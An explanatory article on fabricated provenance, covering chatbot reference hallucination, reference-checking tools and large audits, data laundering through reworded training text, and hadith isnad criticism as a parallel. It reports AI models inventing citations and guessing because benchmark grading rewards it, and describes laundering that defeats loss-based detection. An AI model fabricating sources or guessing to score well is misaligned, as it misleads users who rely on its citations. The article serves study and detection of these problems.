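# Detecting fabricated provenance in AI citations and synthetic training data

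## What provenance is and how it can be false

Provenance is an account of where a thing came from and how it reached its present holder. A painting's provenance, for example, lists its owners back to the artist's studio. For data, *PROV-DM*, a specification from the web standards consortium W3C, defines provenance as information about the "entities, activities, and people" behind a thing, which helps a reader judge whether the thing is reliable.

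People have given false provenance, deliberately or by mistake, for as long as provenance has mattered. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have added two new forms of the problem. They learn from a large body of text to predict which words come next, and when asked for sources they sometimes cite books and articles that nobody wrote. They also produce text in bulk, and some of it enters the training data of later models under labels that credit it to people. Scholars of Islam have worked on a similar problem for more than a thousand years in studying hadith, reports of what Muhammad said or did. Many of these reports reached them with an invented text, an invented line of witnesses, or both.

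### The form of a provenance claim

A footnote, a hadith and a dataset label each contain a claim of the form "x came from y through z", where x is the text or data, y is the source, and z is the route between them.

A footnote links an author's sentence to a cited work but usually doesn't say how the author got one from the other. Readers assume that the author opened the work and took the point from it. A hadith does record how its text was passed down. It consists of the matn, which is the text of the report, and the isnad, a list of transmitters in which each person reports receiving the text from the one before. Brown (2021), in *Authenticating Hadith and the History of Hadith Criticism*, quotes the eighth-century scholar Ibn al-Mubarak on the need for an isnad: without it, "whoever wanted could say whatever they wanted". A dataset label is closer to a footnote. It names an origin and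 often a method of collection, but the buyer has to take both on trust.

Two hypothetical cases illustrate different ways provenance can be false. In the first, a student asks a chatbot whether barley grows deeper roots in dry summers. The chatbot says yes and cites M. Hartley and D. Osei, "Root Depth in Upland Barley under Summer Drought", *Journal of Upland Agronomy* 14 (2019), pp. 113–129, but no such article exists. In the second, a company sells 10,000 restaurant reviews labeled "written by people", but a language model wrote all of them.

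### How a language model writes a reference

A chatbot can produce a reference by retrieval or by prediction alone. In retrieval, software sends a query to a search engine or catalogue, and the model copies the title, authors and year from the record that comes back. In prediction alone, the model generates the reference word by word without consulting a list of real articles. After writing "Hartley, M. and", for example, it computes a probability for each possible next word, picks a likely one, and continues in the same way to the last page number.

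*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts regularities such as spelling, which a model learns from many examples, with arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday, which follow no pattern. The layout of a reference is a regularity, but whether a certain Hartley wrote about barley in 2019 is an arbitrary fact. The barley reference looks perfect because the model reproduces the layout correctly and fills in likely details. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. One answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The other two gave different, equally believable titles, and none of the three got the title or the year right.

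The same paper derives a floor for such errors. Let V be the set of plausible statements that are true and E the set of plausible statements that are false. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge of truth by counting a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Write err_iiv for the share of statements that this judge gets wrong when half of them are true and half false, and err for the share of falsehoods in what the model itself writes. Then

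err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and is small after ordinary training. For references the term |V|/|E| should be tiny as well, since for every real title there are a great many plausible ones that nobody has used. A model that cannot tell real titles from unused ones will therefore write unused ones. A related result concerns facts that the training text contains exactly once: if 20% of birthdays are like that, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An obscure article that turns up once in the training text is presumably in the same position.

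These bounds apply to a model that has only been pretrained. Later training can teach it to answer "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still invent answers after this training because of how they are graded. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that guesses outscores one that answers "I don't know".

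Researchers at Anthropic, writing in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, examined the inside of one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to find out where it fails to admit ignorance. They found a group of internal signals that push the model towards declining to answer, which are active by default but suppressed by signals for a familiar name. The model declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. When asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not co-write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default signals, even though the model could not recall his papers. The model declined here too when the researchers damped the familiar-name signals, but the damping had to be strong, and they think they have found only part of the mechanism.

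Models with web search still make many errors in references. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three such models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. The models got 92.7% of individual fields right for highly cited papers, but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely on memory even when they search. That is plausible, though new papers are also harder for a search engine to find. Their remedy provides better evidence that writing the reference itself introduces errors. They used a program, not a model, to fetch each record from a bibliographic database, then let the models correct their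 references against it. The share of references with no errors rose to 78.3%. Most of the original errors were omissions, and the models had made up only 1.8% of the fields. But every request concerned a real paper, so the models had little occasion to invent a whole work.

### Synthetic data, distillation and laundering

Synthetic data is training data that a model or other program generates, rather than data recorded from people or the world. The term is also used more broadly. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (Offenhuber, 2025) lists simulations that serve as benchmarks, real records with noise added for privacy, imitations built from real datasets, and wholly invented training examples. None of this is dishonest in itself. Microsoft's Face Synthetics dataset, for example, consists of rendered 3D faces and is openly named as synthetic. But Offenhuber points out that data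 can serve as evidence only if someone can show a chain of custody back to their origin, and invented examples have no real-world origin. Engineers judge them by how well the resulting model performs. Invented restaurant reviews might train a good model and still be worthless as evidence of what diners think.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student may learn from text the teacher writes, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Engineers mostly use distillation to get a small model that is cheap to run and behaves like a large one. It adds a step to the provenance chain, because what the teacher learned from its sources can reach the student, whose developer may never have seen those sources.

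Data laundering exploits links of this kind. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, describe a company that takes texts it has no right to use, has them reworded without changing their meaning, trains on the rewrites, and later denies having used the originals. The denial is also a provenance claim, namely that x did not come from y. *Data Laundering* (2024) uses the term for a related trick with benchmark scores, in which a teacher model acquires knowledge it should not have and passes it to a student model through distillation, and the student's test result makes the knowledge look legitimate.

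The rewriting works because the usual test for training data depends on wording. Loss is a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of n words it is

loss = −(1/n) · Σ log P(word i | the words before it)

so a text whose every word the model expects has a loss near zero. A strikingly low loss can mean that the model has met the text before. Li and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, either on Wikipedia articles or on the same articles in a lyrical rewrite. In the first case loss separated the training articles from unseen ones without a mistake. In the second, loss on the original articles was little better than a coin toss. They staged the laundering themselves, so the experiment is no guide to how often companies do it.

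### Ways a citation fails

The barley reference is false in the simplest way because its source does not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found a sharp rise in 2023 in the share of scientific references that match no known title. Because a missing source may once have existed, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates stale web links, which used to work, from links that never did.

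Suppose instead that Hartley and Osei did write the article, but in 2017 and for a different journal. The source then exists, but its details are wrong. *CiteAudit* (2026) sorts such errors into wrong venues, wrong years and false identifiers. False identifiers include real ones that belong to another work. Rao and Callison-Burch also classify wrong values by where they came from. They call a value "substituted" if it belongs to another real paper or version, and "fabricated" if it has no source. A substituted value suggests that the model used the wrong record, while a fabricated one suggests that it had no record.

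The line between a missing source and a garbled one is partly a matter of convention. A reference with a nearly correct title, one real author and the wrong journal can be read as a garbled reference to a real article or as an invention. *CiteAudit* always counts a reference with errors in two or more fields as hallucinated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, is much stricter, counting a reference only if repeated searches by hand find no matching publication and the reference contains demonstrably false details. These different definitions alone make published fabrication rates hard to compare.

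A citation can also be accurate in every detail but fail to support the claim. For example, Hartley and Osei might have found that drought makes barley roots shallower. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document about Berlin's night-life.

The remaining failure is the hardest to see. The cited article exists, its details are right and it supports the chatbot's answer, but the chatbot produced that answer from its training and attached the article afterwards. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They count a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A reader who looks up a post-rationalized citation will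 find the claim confirmed, but the citation still falsifies z, which undermines any judgement of the answer that rests on how the system reached it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, pasted a few words of a model's own answer into a passage it had not cited, and on questions drawn from Wikipedia roughly one citation in seven moved to the altered passage.

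### Ways a dataset label fails

The label on the restaurant reviews gives the wrong origin. It says people, and the reviews came from a model.

If diners did write 10,000 reviews, but the company had a model rewrite each one to remove names and fix the grammar, the label "written by people" would be half true. It would correctly describe where the reviews began but mislead the buyer about the finished text, because it leaves out of z a generation step of the kind that laundering conceals.

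A label can also give the correct origin and route but the wrong permissions. Suppose the diners wrote every word and nobody altered anything, but the label says that they agreed to commercial use when they had agreed only to publication on a website. A company can pass on only the rights that it received, so one careless step makes the permission claim false for everyone who receives the data afterward. The diners would struggle to discover the error because, as Li and colleagues note, rights holders can usually only query a finished model, and developers rarely disclose their sources.

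### True texts with false chains

Either a text or its chain of transmission (isnad) can be false without the other being false, as hadith critics saw early. Brown, who reports the judgements of Muslim critics and not those of modern historians, thinks forgers of isnads were arguably more active than forgers of texts. For example, the eighth-century theologian ʿAmr ibn ʿUbayd wanted to use the saying "He who carries weapons against us is not one of us" in debate. His opponents accepted the saying as authentic, but he had no isnad of his own for it, so he claimed to have it from his teacher al-Hasan al-Basri, who had never transmitted it from Muhammad. Similarly, a chatbot can state a correct fact about barley and credit it to an invented article. Checking the fact will not reveal that the article doesn't exist.

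A sound chain of transmission can also accompany a text that is partly false. Sufyan ibn ʿUyaynah passed on a hadith in which Muhammad seeks refuge from four misfortunes, and remarked that the original had three, "but I added one, and I do not know which one it is". The modern counterpart is a correct citation of a real article for a finding that the article does not contain.

Sometimes both are false, and the number of chains can then mislead readers. Brown describes how one man forged a notebook of hadiths in praise of reason. Three others in turn gave the same reports new isnads, so a later reader could find four sets of isnads, leading to four different scholars, for things Muhammad never said.

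### Forgery, error and unintended invention

Brown's use of "forgery" includes accidents. The word is more useful when limited to deliberate falsehood, as with Abu ʿIsmah, who admitted inventing hadiths on the virtues of Qur'an chapters because he thought people were neglecting the Qur'an for law and history.

An error starts from something real, so someone investigating it can hope to find the original. For example, Ibn Majah's collection contains a hadith that whoever prays much at night will have a handsome face by day. According to IslamQA's *Is this Hadith authentic and suitable to quote?*, a scholar named Sharik said these words, and his student misunderstood him and passed them on as Muhammad's.

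The barley article is neither a deliberate forgery nor a garbled version of a real source. It is an unintended invention, and in this respect language models differ from most of the hadith transmitters. People later in the chain can still be at fault. A student who cites the article in an essay without looking for it has vouched for it. If the company knows that a model wrote its reviews, the label is a forgery, even if nobody meant to deceive when the text was generated. Intent can differ from one person and step to the next, and the finished item seldom shows it.

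*A Famous Report About Pious Fabrication in Hadith* (Little, 2022) shows how unclear provenance can be. It examines a remark by the critic Yahya ibn Saʿid al-Qattan that he had never seen the pious more dishonest about anything than they were about hadith. One version drops a transmitter from the isnad (the chain of transmission), another credits the remark to a different scholar, and a third adds a mention of asceticism. Little attributes the changes to interpolation, contamination or error without deciding between them. Brown quotes the version that mentions asceticism.

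### Error rates

Any test for false provenance makes mistakes. Its false-positive rate is the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. Li and colleagues set their loss test to flag 5% of the texts the model had never seen. At that setting, the test flagged every original when run on the model trained on the originals, but only 4% of them when run on the model trained on the lyrical rewrites, about the same as flagging at random.

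How far to trust a flag also depends on the base rate, which is the share of false items among everything tested. If 20 of 1,000 references are invented, a test that catches all 20 and has a false-positive rate of 5% will also flag 49 of the 980 real ones, so about seven in ten flags will be wrong. If 500 were invented, the same test would raise 525 flags, and only 25 would be wrong.

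## Checking whether a cited source exists

A reference checker is a program that looks for a record of each work in a reference list. Most checkers follow the same basic steps, and the barley reference can serve as an example.

### The steps of a check

The program first has to extract the references from the paper. Most papers circulate as PDFs, which store text by its position on the page, so a reference that runs over a page break can come out in pieces. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that GROBID, a widely used extraction program, sometimes recovered only about 10 references from a paper that had 50.

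The next step is parsing, which splits a reference into fields such as authors, title, journal, year and identifier. A parsing mistake can make a real work look invented. For example, if the parser takes "Journal of Upland Agronomy" for the title, no article will match it. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, compared parsing methods for their checker, CiteTracer. Fixed rules got the author field right 85.6% of the time, and a language model that reread the text raised this to 98.2%.

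The program then looks for the work. If the reference has a DOI, the permanent code that a publisher registers for an article, the program can fetch the record directly. It must also compare that record with the reference, because a working DOI can belong to a different article. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, examined 33 DOIs that GPT-4o had attached to fabricated references and found that 21 led to real but unrelated articles.

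When a reference has no identifier, the program searches indexes by title. It needs several because each has gaps. DBLP covers computer science, PubMed covers medicine, and Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are broader. CiteTracer starts with the source that takes the least work to search, a store of references it has already verified. It follows any link in the reference, queries eight scholarly sources at once, and finally searches the web. It stops as soon as the evidence supports the reference.

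Titles seldom match letter for letter, so checkers measure how close they are. The Levenshtein distance d between two titles is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Sakai and colleagues compute

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer title)

and accept a match at 0.9 or above. Suppose there were a real article called "Root Depth in Upland Barley under Winter Drought". Changing "Summer" to "Winter" takes four substitutions in a title of 48 characters, so the similarity is 0.92 and the invented title passes. The authors' names would probably give it away.

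Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, studied a checker that combines the fields into one score:

S = 0.60 · title + 0.25 · authors + 0.15 · journal

The checker scores each field of a reference from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the closest real paper, then combines the scores into a weighted total. It labels the reference "verified" at 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" below 60. In a test on 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, it labeled 66 likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified. In the partial group, titles averaged 93.6 points but author names only 8.1. The names were therefore much better evidence of fabrication, yet the formula gives them less than half the weight of the title. A perfect title earns 60 points by itself, so a reference with one is always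 labeled at least partial, even if every author is wrong.

The last step is to judge the doubtful cases, usually with a language model. A web page that repeats a reference doesn't show that the work exists. *CITEANCHOR* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) describes an invented survey on "efficient deployment of large language models". One checker accepted it because a web page reproduced the title and authors, although the survey's identifier belonged to another paper.

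The judge also has to distinguish details that an index contradicts from details that no index covers. If an index lists the barley article on pages 201–215, then "pp. 113–129" is wrong, but if no index gives page numbers, the cited pages can't be checked. CiteTracer puts such references in a separate class, "potential", and leaves them for a person to review. This class also includes references with author names that might be variants, such as "Kate" for "Katherine".

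### An audit of 111 million references

Some real works appear in no index, so a failed search does not by itself show that a reference is invented. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, measures how the share of references without a match has changed since language models came into wide use, rather than judging each reference individually. The audit covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law) hold preprints, which are papers that authors post before journal review. PubMed Central holds published biomedical papers.

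In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues explain how they narrowed down the unmatched references. They set aside the 18.2% that had no title, then searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for the rest and found no match for 4.9% of them. They used a small language model to remove references to news articles, policy documents and other non-academic sources, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. They then extracted badly parsed titles again and repeated the search, which reduced it to 1.54%.

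The researchers searched Google Scholar last. They accepted a reference if they found the work itself, or if at least three records cited it or mentioned its title. They required three because Google Scholar may list an invented work after indexing just one paper that cites it.

The references left over are a mixture of inventions and ordinary failures. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so Zhao and colleagues use that month as the baseline and estimate

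U = α + ε(t) + γ(v) + η

Here U is 1 if a reference has no match and 0 if it has one, α is a constant, and η is random error. The term γ(v) adjusts for the journal or other venue named in the reference, since some venues are harder to find than others. The term ε(t) is the change in the unmatched rate between November 2022 and month t. Multiplying ε(t) by the number of references in month t gives the estimated number of fabricated references.

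Suppose 1% of references had no match in November 2022 and 1.4% have none now. Among 100,000 current references, 1,400 would have no match. The method would count 400 of these as fabricated, but it would not identify which 400.

| Archive | Papers | References | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
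| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data stop in August 2025, so the team fitted an exponential curve to the monthly estimates and extended it to December. This gave an estimate of 146,932 fabricated references for the year.

That figure assumes that nothing else made references harder to match after 2022. Very recent works may be missing from the indexes, for instance, though the Google Scholar search should find most of them. Other evidence points to language models, as the arXiv subfields whose abstracts look most machine-written also tend to have the highest rates, with a correlation of 0.44. The estimate could also be too low, because lenient title matching accepts some invented references.

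The fabricated references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. Zhao and colleagues think that authors take a mixture of real and invented suggestions from a model and don't check them all. The rates are highest for single authors and small teams. On arXiv, the last-named authors on affected papers had published 62.1% less before 2023 than those on comparable papers.

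Existing checks remove few of these references. By August 2025, the estimated rate of fabricated references in submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected was 2.2%, well above the rate in accepted papers. But 78.8% of fabricated references still got through, which is unsurprising because moderators don't systematically audit reference lists. The team also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Authors and editors therefore rarely correct a reference list before publication. The estimate excludes preprints that no journal accepted, so it doesn't measure how many fabricated references journals screen out in total.

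Fabricated author lists differ from real ones in several ways. On arXiv, the names in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than those in real ones to match any known author. When a name did match, it tended to belong to someone prominent, with 68.8% more publications than authors in comparable real references. The fabricated lists were also shorter and less often put the senior researcher last, which is the custom in many fields. These differences are averages over many references and are too weak to show that any single reference is fabricated.

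### Audits in medicine and computational linguistics

Maxim Topaz and colleagues published an audit of biomedical papers as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains that their program looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record it found with the details in the reference. If they didn't match, the program searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The audit counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them, and as an error if the title was real but the identifier was wrong.

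The 97.1 million references included 4,046 fabricated ones, which appeared in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023. By 2025 the rate had risen to one in 458, and in early 2026 (the first seven weeks) it reached one in 277. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 60% of the 30 references that the program checked were fabricated. The fabricated references all fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

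The two audits agree on the direction but differ widely on the amount. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice what Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years. Much of the gap probably comes from which references each team examined. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues started with 125.6 million references but verified only those with a DOI or PubMed identifier. This excluded some 28 million references, which may include many fabrications because an invented article has no identifier of its own.

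The Lancet team also estimated that 91% of its findings were correct but, as Practical Neurology reports, did not estimate how many fabrications it had missed. Its count of identified cases is best read as a minimum, and the larger number as an uncertain estimate of all cases.

Sakai and colleagues studied the 17,842 papers from six computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Out of 741,656 references, their program flagged 4,104 that seemed to cite work from this field or from arXiv but had no match. They then checked the flagged papers by hand, stopping at the first fabricated reference in each. The number of papers found to contain one rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%).

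Only one flagged paper in ten contained a fabricated reference, but the proportion was much higher among papers with several flags. Fabrications appeared in 5% of papers with one flag, 61% of those with four, and all ten of those with nine or more. Parsing errors seldom occur several times in one paper, so several flags together are much stronger evidence than one. But two thirds of the papers with fabrications had only one or two flags, so an editor who ignored papers with so few flags would miss most of them.

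### How often models invent references

Fabricated references are far more common in model output than in published papers. Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on mental health and found that 35 of its 176 references (19.9%) were fabricated. The rate was 6% for major depression and higher for two less familiar topics, binge eating disorder (28%) and body dysmorphic disorder (29%). Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2026 study that found fabrication rates of 14% to 95% across 13 models without web search.

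*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026) compares models' answers to questions about a childhood operation. Reviewers could not find 13 of DeepSeek's 39 references or 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33, and counted them as fabricated. They verified all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a tool that answers medical questions from published research. They counted none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 references as fabricated either, but 34 were general mentions of "guidelines" with too little detail to check.

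Search therefore seems to prevent many wholly invented citations. Rao and Callison-Burch's own test of models with web search is consistent with this, although it covered only real papers. None of these tests compared the same model with and without search, and newer models have replaced nearly all of those tested.

### Three detectors compared

Three research groups published detectors in 2026 that combine database searches with a language model's judgement. Each reports how many false references its detector catches and, where the test allows it, how many genuine ones it wrongly flags. A common summary is the F1 score:

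F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged references that are false, and recall is the share of false references that the detector flags. The table gives results on references from real manuscripts.

| Detector | How it decides | Test set | False references caught | Genuine references flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | Searches the web, then scholarly sites; every field must agree | 467 false, 2,889 genuine | 444 (95.1%) | 149 (5.2%) | 0.838 |
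| CiteAnchor | Applies different rules to papers, books and web pages; treats a missing field as no evidence | The same set | 378 (80.9%) | 54 (1.9%) | 0.841 |
| CiteTracer | Compares field by field, then sends doubtful cases to one of three specialized judges | 957 false, none genuine | 929 (97.1%) | Not measurable | None |

CiteTracer's result is not comparable with the others because its test set consists of references that conference organizers had already identified as fabricated, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%. Li, Lin and Ma measured false alarms on a different set, which they built by altering real references. On that set, CiteTracer wrongly flagged 3.3% of genuine references as hallucinated when it read clean bibliographic files, and 6.8% when it read PDFs.

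CiteAudit and CiteAnchor have almost the same F1 but suit different uses. About one reference in seven is false in their test set, but the estimated rate on arXiv is close to one in 250. If one in 250 were false among 100,000 references, CiteAudit would catch about 380 of the 400 false ones and wrongly flag about 5,100 others. CiteAnchor would catch about 324 and wrongly flag about 1,900. Most flags from both tools would be wrong, but a journal with few staff could follow up CiteAnchor's more easily.

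The two published scores also come from different language models. When Tong and colleagues ran both detectors with GPT-5.6 Luna, CiteAudit's F1 fell to 0.762, compared with 0.841 for CiteAnchor. When they gave the same model the records CiteAnchor had retrieved and asked for a single overall verdict, the score dropped to 0.643. Much of the gain evidently comes from comparing the records with the reference field by field, not just from finding them.

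Artificially altered references can be an easier test than references from real manuscripts. *CiteAudit* reports that GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in an artificial test set, but 1,379 of the 2,889 genuine references in a real-world set. The artificial set started from clean official records, whereas references in manuscripts are often incomplete or oddly formatted. *CiteTracer* also biases its artificial test by using the same twelve categories to create the errors and to design the detector.

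Many of the "false" references in these tests have a real source. Tong and colleagues tried to trace 423 of the false references in CiteAudit's real-world set. They identified a unique real source for 252 of them and could not establish one for the other 171. In 185 of the 252 cases, only the author list was wrong. One reference, for example, gave the title of a real paper on molecular data but listed ten authors, seven of whom had nothing to do with it.

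CiteAnchor tries to name the real work if there is one and otherwise offers no correction. It got both the verdict and the source right for 74.7% of the 423 references. GPT-5.6 Luna with ordinary web search did so for 58.4%, and it did especially badly on references with no identifiable source, where it either accepted the reference or proposed a wrong source 69% of the time.

### Five available tools

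Badalova and Mayr tested five publicly available tools. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand, found problems in 33, and compared the tools' output with their own verdicts.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

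The two tools that caught nearly all of the 33 problem references also flagged about half of the genuine ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed 15 of the 33. The test is small, and 26 of the problem references come from one document, so the ranking could easily change with other papers.

Hallucinator's detection rate varied widely between tests. It caught 29 of 33 problem references here, but only 212 of 800 when Li, Lin and Ma ran it on PDFs of their altered references. Many of those references were wrong only in the year, venue or page number, and Hallucinator relies mainly on titles and authors.

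Badalova and Mayr trace the tools' mistakes largely to the early steps of the check. The programs misread references in PDFs, mishandle formatting in bibliographic files, and search databases that don't cover every field. HalRef, for example, is designed for the page layout of one family of conferences. Some tools also depend on extra software that users must set up correctly.

Query limits can also cause a genuine reference to be labeled "likely hallucinated." A database may reject requests from a program that sends too many, and Neralla and colleagues found that their checker then gives the reference a score of zero, the same as if it had searched and found nothing.

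### Questioning the model

An older approach, which Neralla and colleagues attribute to Agrawal and colleagues, needs no database. It looks for inconsistencies in the author lists that a model gives for a reference. For example, a user could ask a chatbot in ten new conversations who wrote "Root Depth in Upland Barley under Summer Drought". If the model had learned of a real article, it should name the same people nearly every time, but if it had invented the title, it will probably give different names each time.

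The method works best with the model that wrote the reference, but an editor seldom knows which model that was. It can also flag a genuine but obscure article, because the model may have learned too little about it to answer consistently, and it will miss a fabricated one if the model gives the same false answers every time.

Asking a model whether a reference is real works poorly when the model can't look anything up. Tong and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna this way on CiteAudit's real-world set. It caught 120 of the 467 false references and wrongly flagged 54 genuine ones. CiteAnchor, which uses the same model with access to databases and the web, caught 378 of the false references and also wrongly flagged 54 genuine ones.

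## How much a missing record proves

Anyone who concludes from a failed lookup that a work does not exist is making an argument from silence. Historians use this term for inferring that something did not exist because a record that should mention it does not. The argument has three premises: the record would have included the thing, the relevant part of the record survives, and the searcher searched it properly.

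An editor who searches Crossref for the barley article assumes that the *Journal of Upland Agronomy* registers its articles there, that nobody has lost or overwritten the entry, and that the search would find the title even if the author had misspelled it. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the search could find nothing even though the article is real.

### Silence as evidence about hadith

Joseph Schacht made the argument from silence a method for dating hadiths in *The Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* (1950). If jurists did not cite a hadith in a debate it would have settled, he inferred that it did not yet exist. Suppose two jurists argued around 770 about whether a buyer could return a lame horse, and neither cited a saying of Muhammad allowing such returns. If the saying first appears in a collection from 850, Schacht would infer that someone invented it between those dates, since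 the jurist who favoured returns would have won by citing it.

Harald Motzki, a leading critic of Schacht's dating methods, objected that the surviving works contain only part of what scholars of the time knew. The jurist in the example may also have lived in a city where nobody had heard the saying.

Ahmed El Shamsy's *The Canonization of Islamic Law* (2013) gives reason to doubt that a hadith would have been decisive. It describes how the jurist al-Shafiʿi (d. 820) argued for basing law on hadith instead of on a community's inherited practice. A jurist who thought the practice of Medina settled the matter had less reason to cite a hadith, even one he knew well.

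In *The Hadith of ʿĀʾišah’s Marital Age*, Little defends the broader view, developed by Schacht, Patricia Crone and others, that the body of hadith developed largely in the eighth and ninth centuries. He relies on a pattern of missing citations. The earliest Islamic epistles cite the Qur'an and appeal vaguely to established custom, but contain no hadiths. Works from the middle of the eighth century mostly cite the Followers, the generation after those who knew Muhammad. Around 800, jurists mostly cite the Companions, who did know him, and from the ninth century onwards they mostly cite Muhammad himself. A lost chapter or an ill-informed jurist could explain one gap, but is unlikely to explain the whole sequence.

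However, a change in what jurists accepted as authority could explain it, and El Shamsy rejects the idea that people progressively moved sayings back to earlier figures. Little's better evidence against El Shamsy is that the same ruling, often in the same words, appears under a Follower's name in one version, a Companion's in another and Muhammad's in a third. Scholars increasingly prized the oldest authorities, so they had a reason to move a saying from a Follower back to Muhammad and hardly any reason to do the opposite, though the Follower might have been repeating a saying he had inherited. Together, the differing versions and the scholars' motive make Little's general trend likely, but they don't show that any particular hadith is late.

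A hadith's absence from a collection helps a historian date it only if the collection should have contained it. Little argues that the report of Aisha's age when she married Muhammad began with her great-nephew Hisham ibn ʿUrwah, a Medinan who moved to Iraq late in life. Part of his case is that the report is missing from the earliest collections from Medina and from Kufa, in Iraq. If Hisham's family had handed the report down in Medina, some trace of it should appear in the Medinan collections. Its absence from an early Egyptian collection would prove much less.

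### What scholarly indexes leave out

Indexes are most complete for recent journal articles in English. They cover books, journals in other languages and older works less well, partly because publishers began registering DOIs only around 2000 and many small journals still don't use them. An indexed work can also be hard to find. For example, a Japanese article may be listed under its Japanese title while the reference gives an English translation.

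Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, ran a checker on 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI search tools that retrieve papers before citing them. The checker flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real works. Some had no DOI. Others had titles that differed between versions of the same study or were missing a word, such as "Unseen" for "Cite Unseen". The test was small and informal, but it shows that a search can fail to find a work that a person could easily identify.

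One remedy is to require different evidence for different kinds of source, as CiteAnchor does. For example, it looks for books in Google Books and checks web pages by following the cited address. When Tong and colleagues removed these adaptations, the detector's F1 score fell by 8.0 points.

Searching the record most likely to list the work also helps. For an old book, that is usually a national library's catalogue, and for an article, it is the journal's table of contents. If volume 14 of the *Journal of Upland Agronomy* has another article on pages 113–129, the editor has evidence that contradicts the reference and no longer has to rely on a missing record.

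Courts can often make this kind of check. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal decided in March 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court examined a brief that repeatedly cited "Kennedy v. Kennedy, 27 Neb. App. 510". The citation refers to page 510 in volume 27 of the state appeals court's reports, but no such case appears there. The court did find an unpublished 2019 opinion called *Kennedy v. Kennedy*, which a search of the published reports alone could have missed. That opinion did not support the lawyer's argument or contain the passage he attributed to it, and the court could not find the passage anywhere else in Nebraska case law.

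The court listed 20 problem authorities and labeled four of them, including *Kennedy*, fictitious cases. Most of the others were real cases, statutes or court rules, but the brief attributed invented quotations or holdings to them. A checker that looked only for missing works would have passed many of these.

### How many flags are correct

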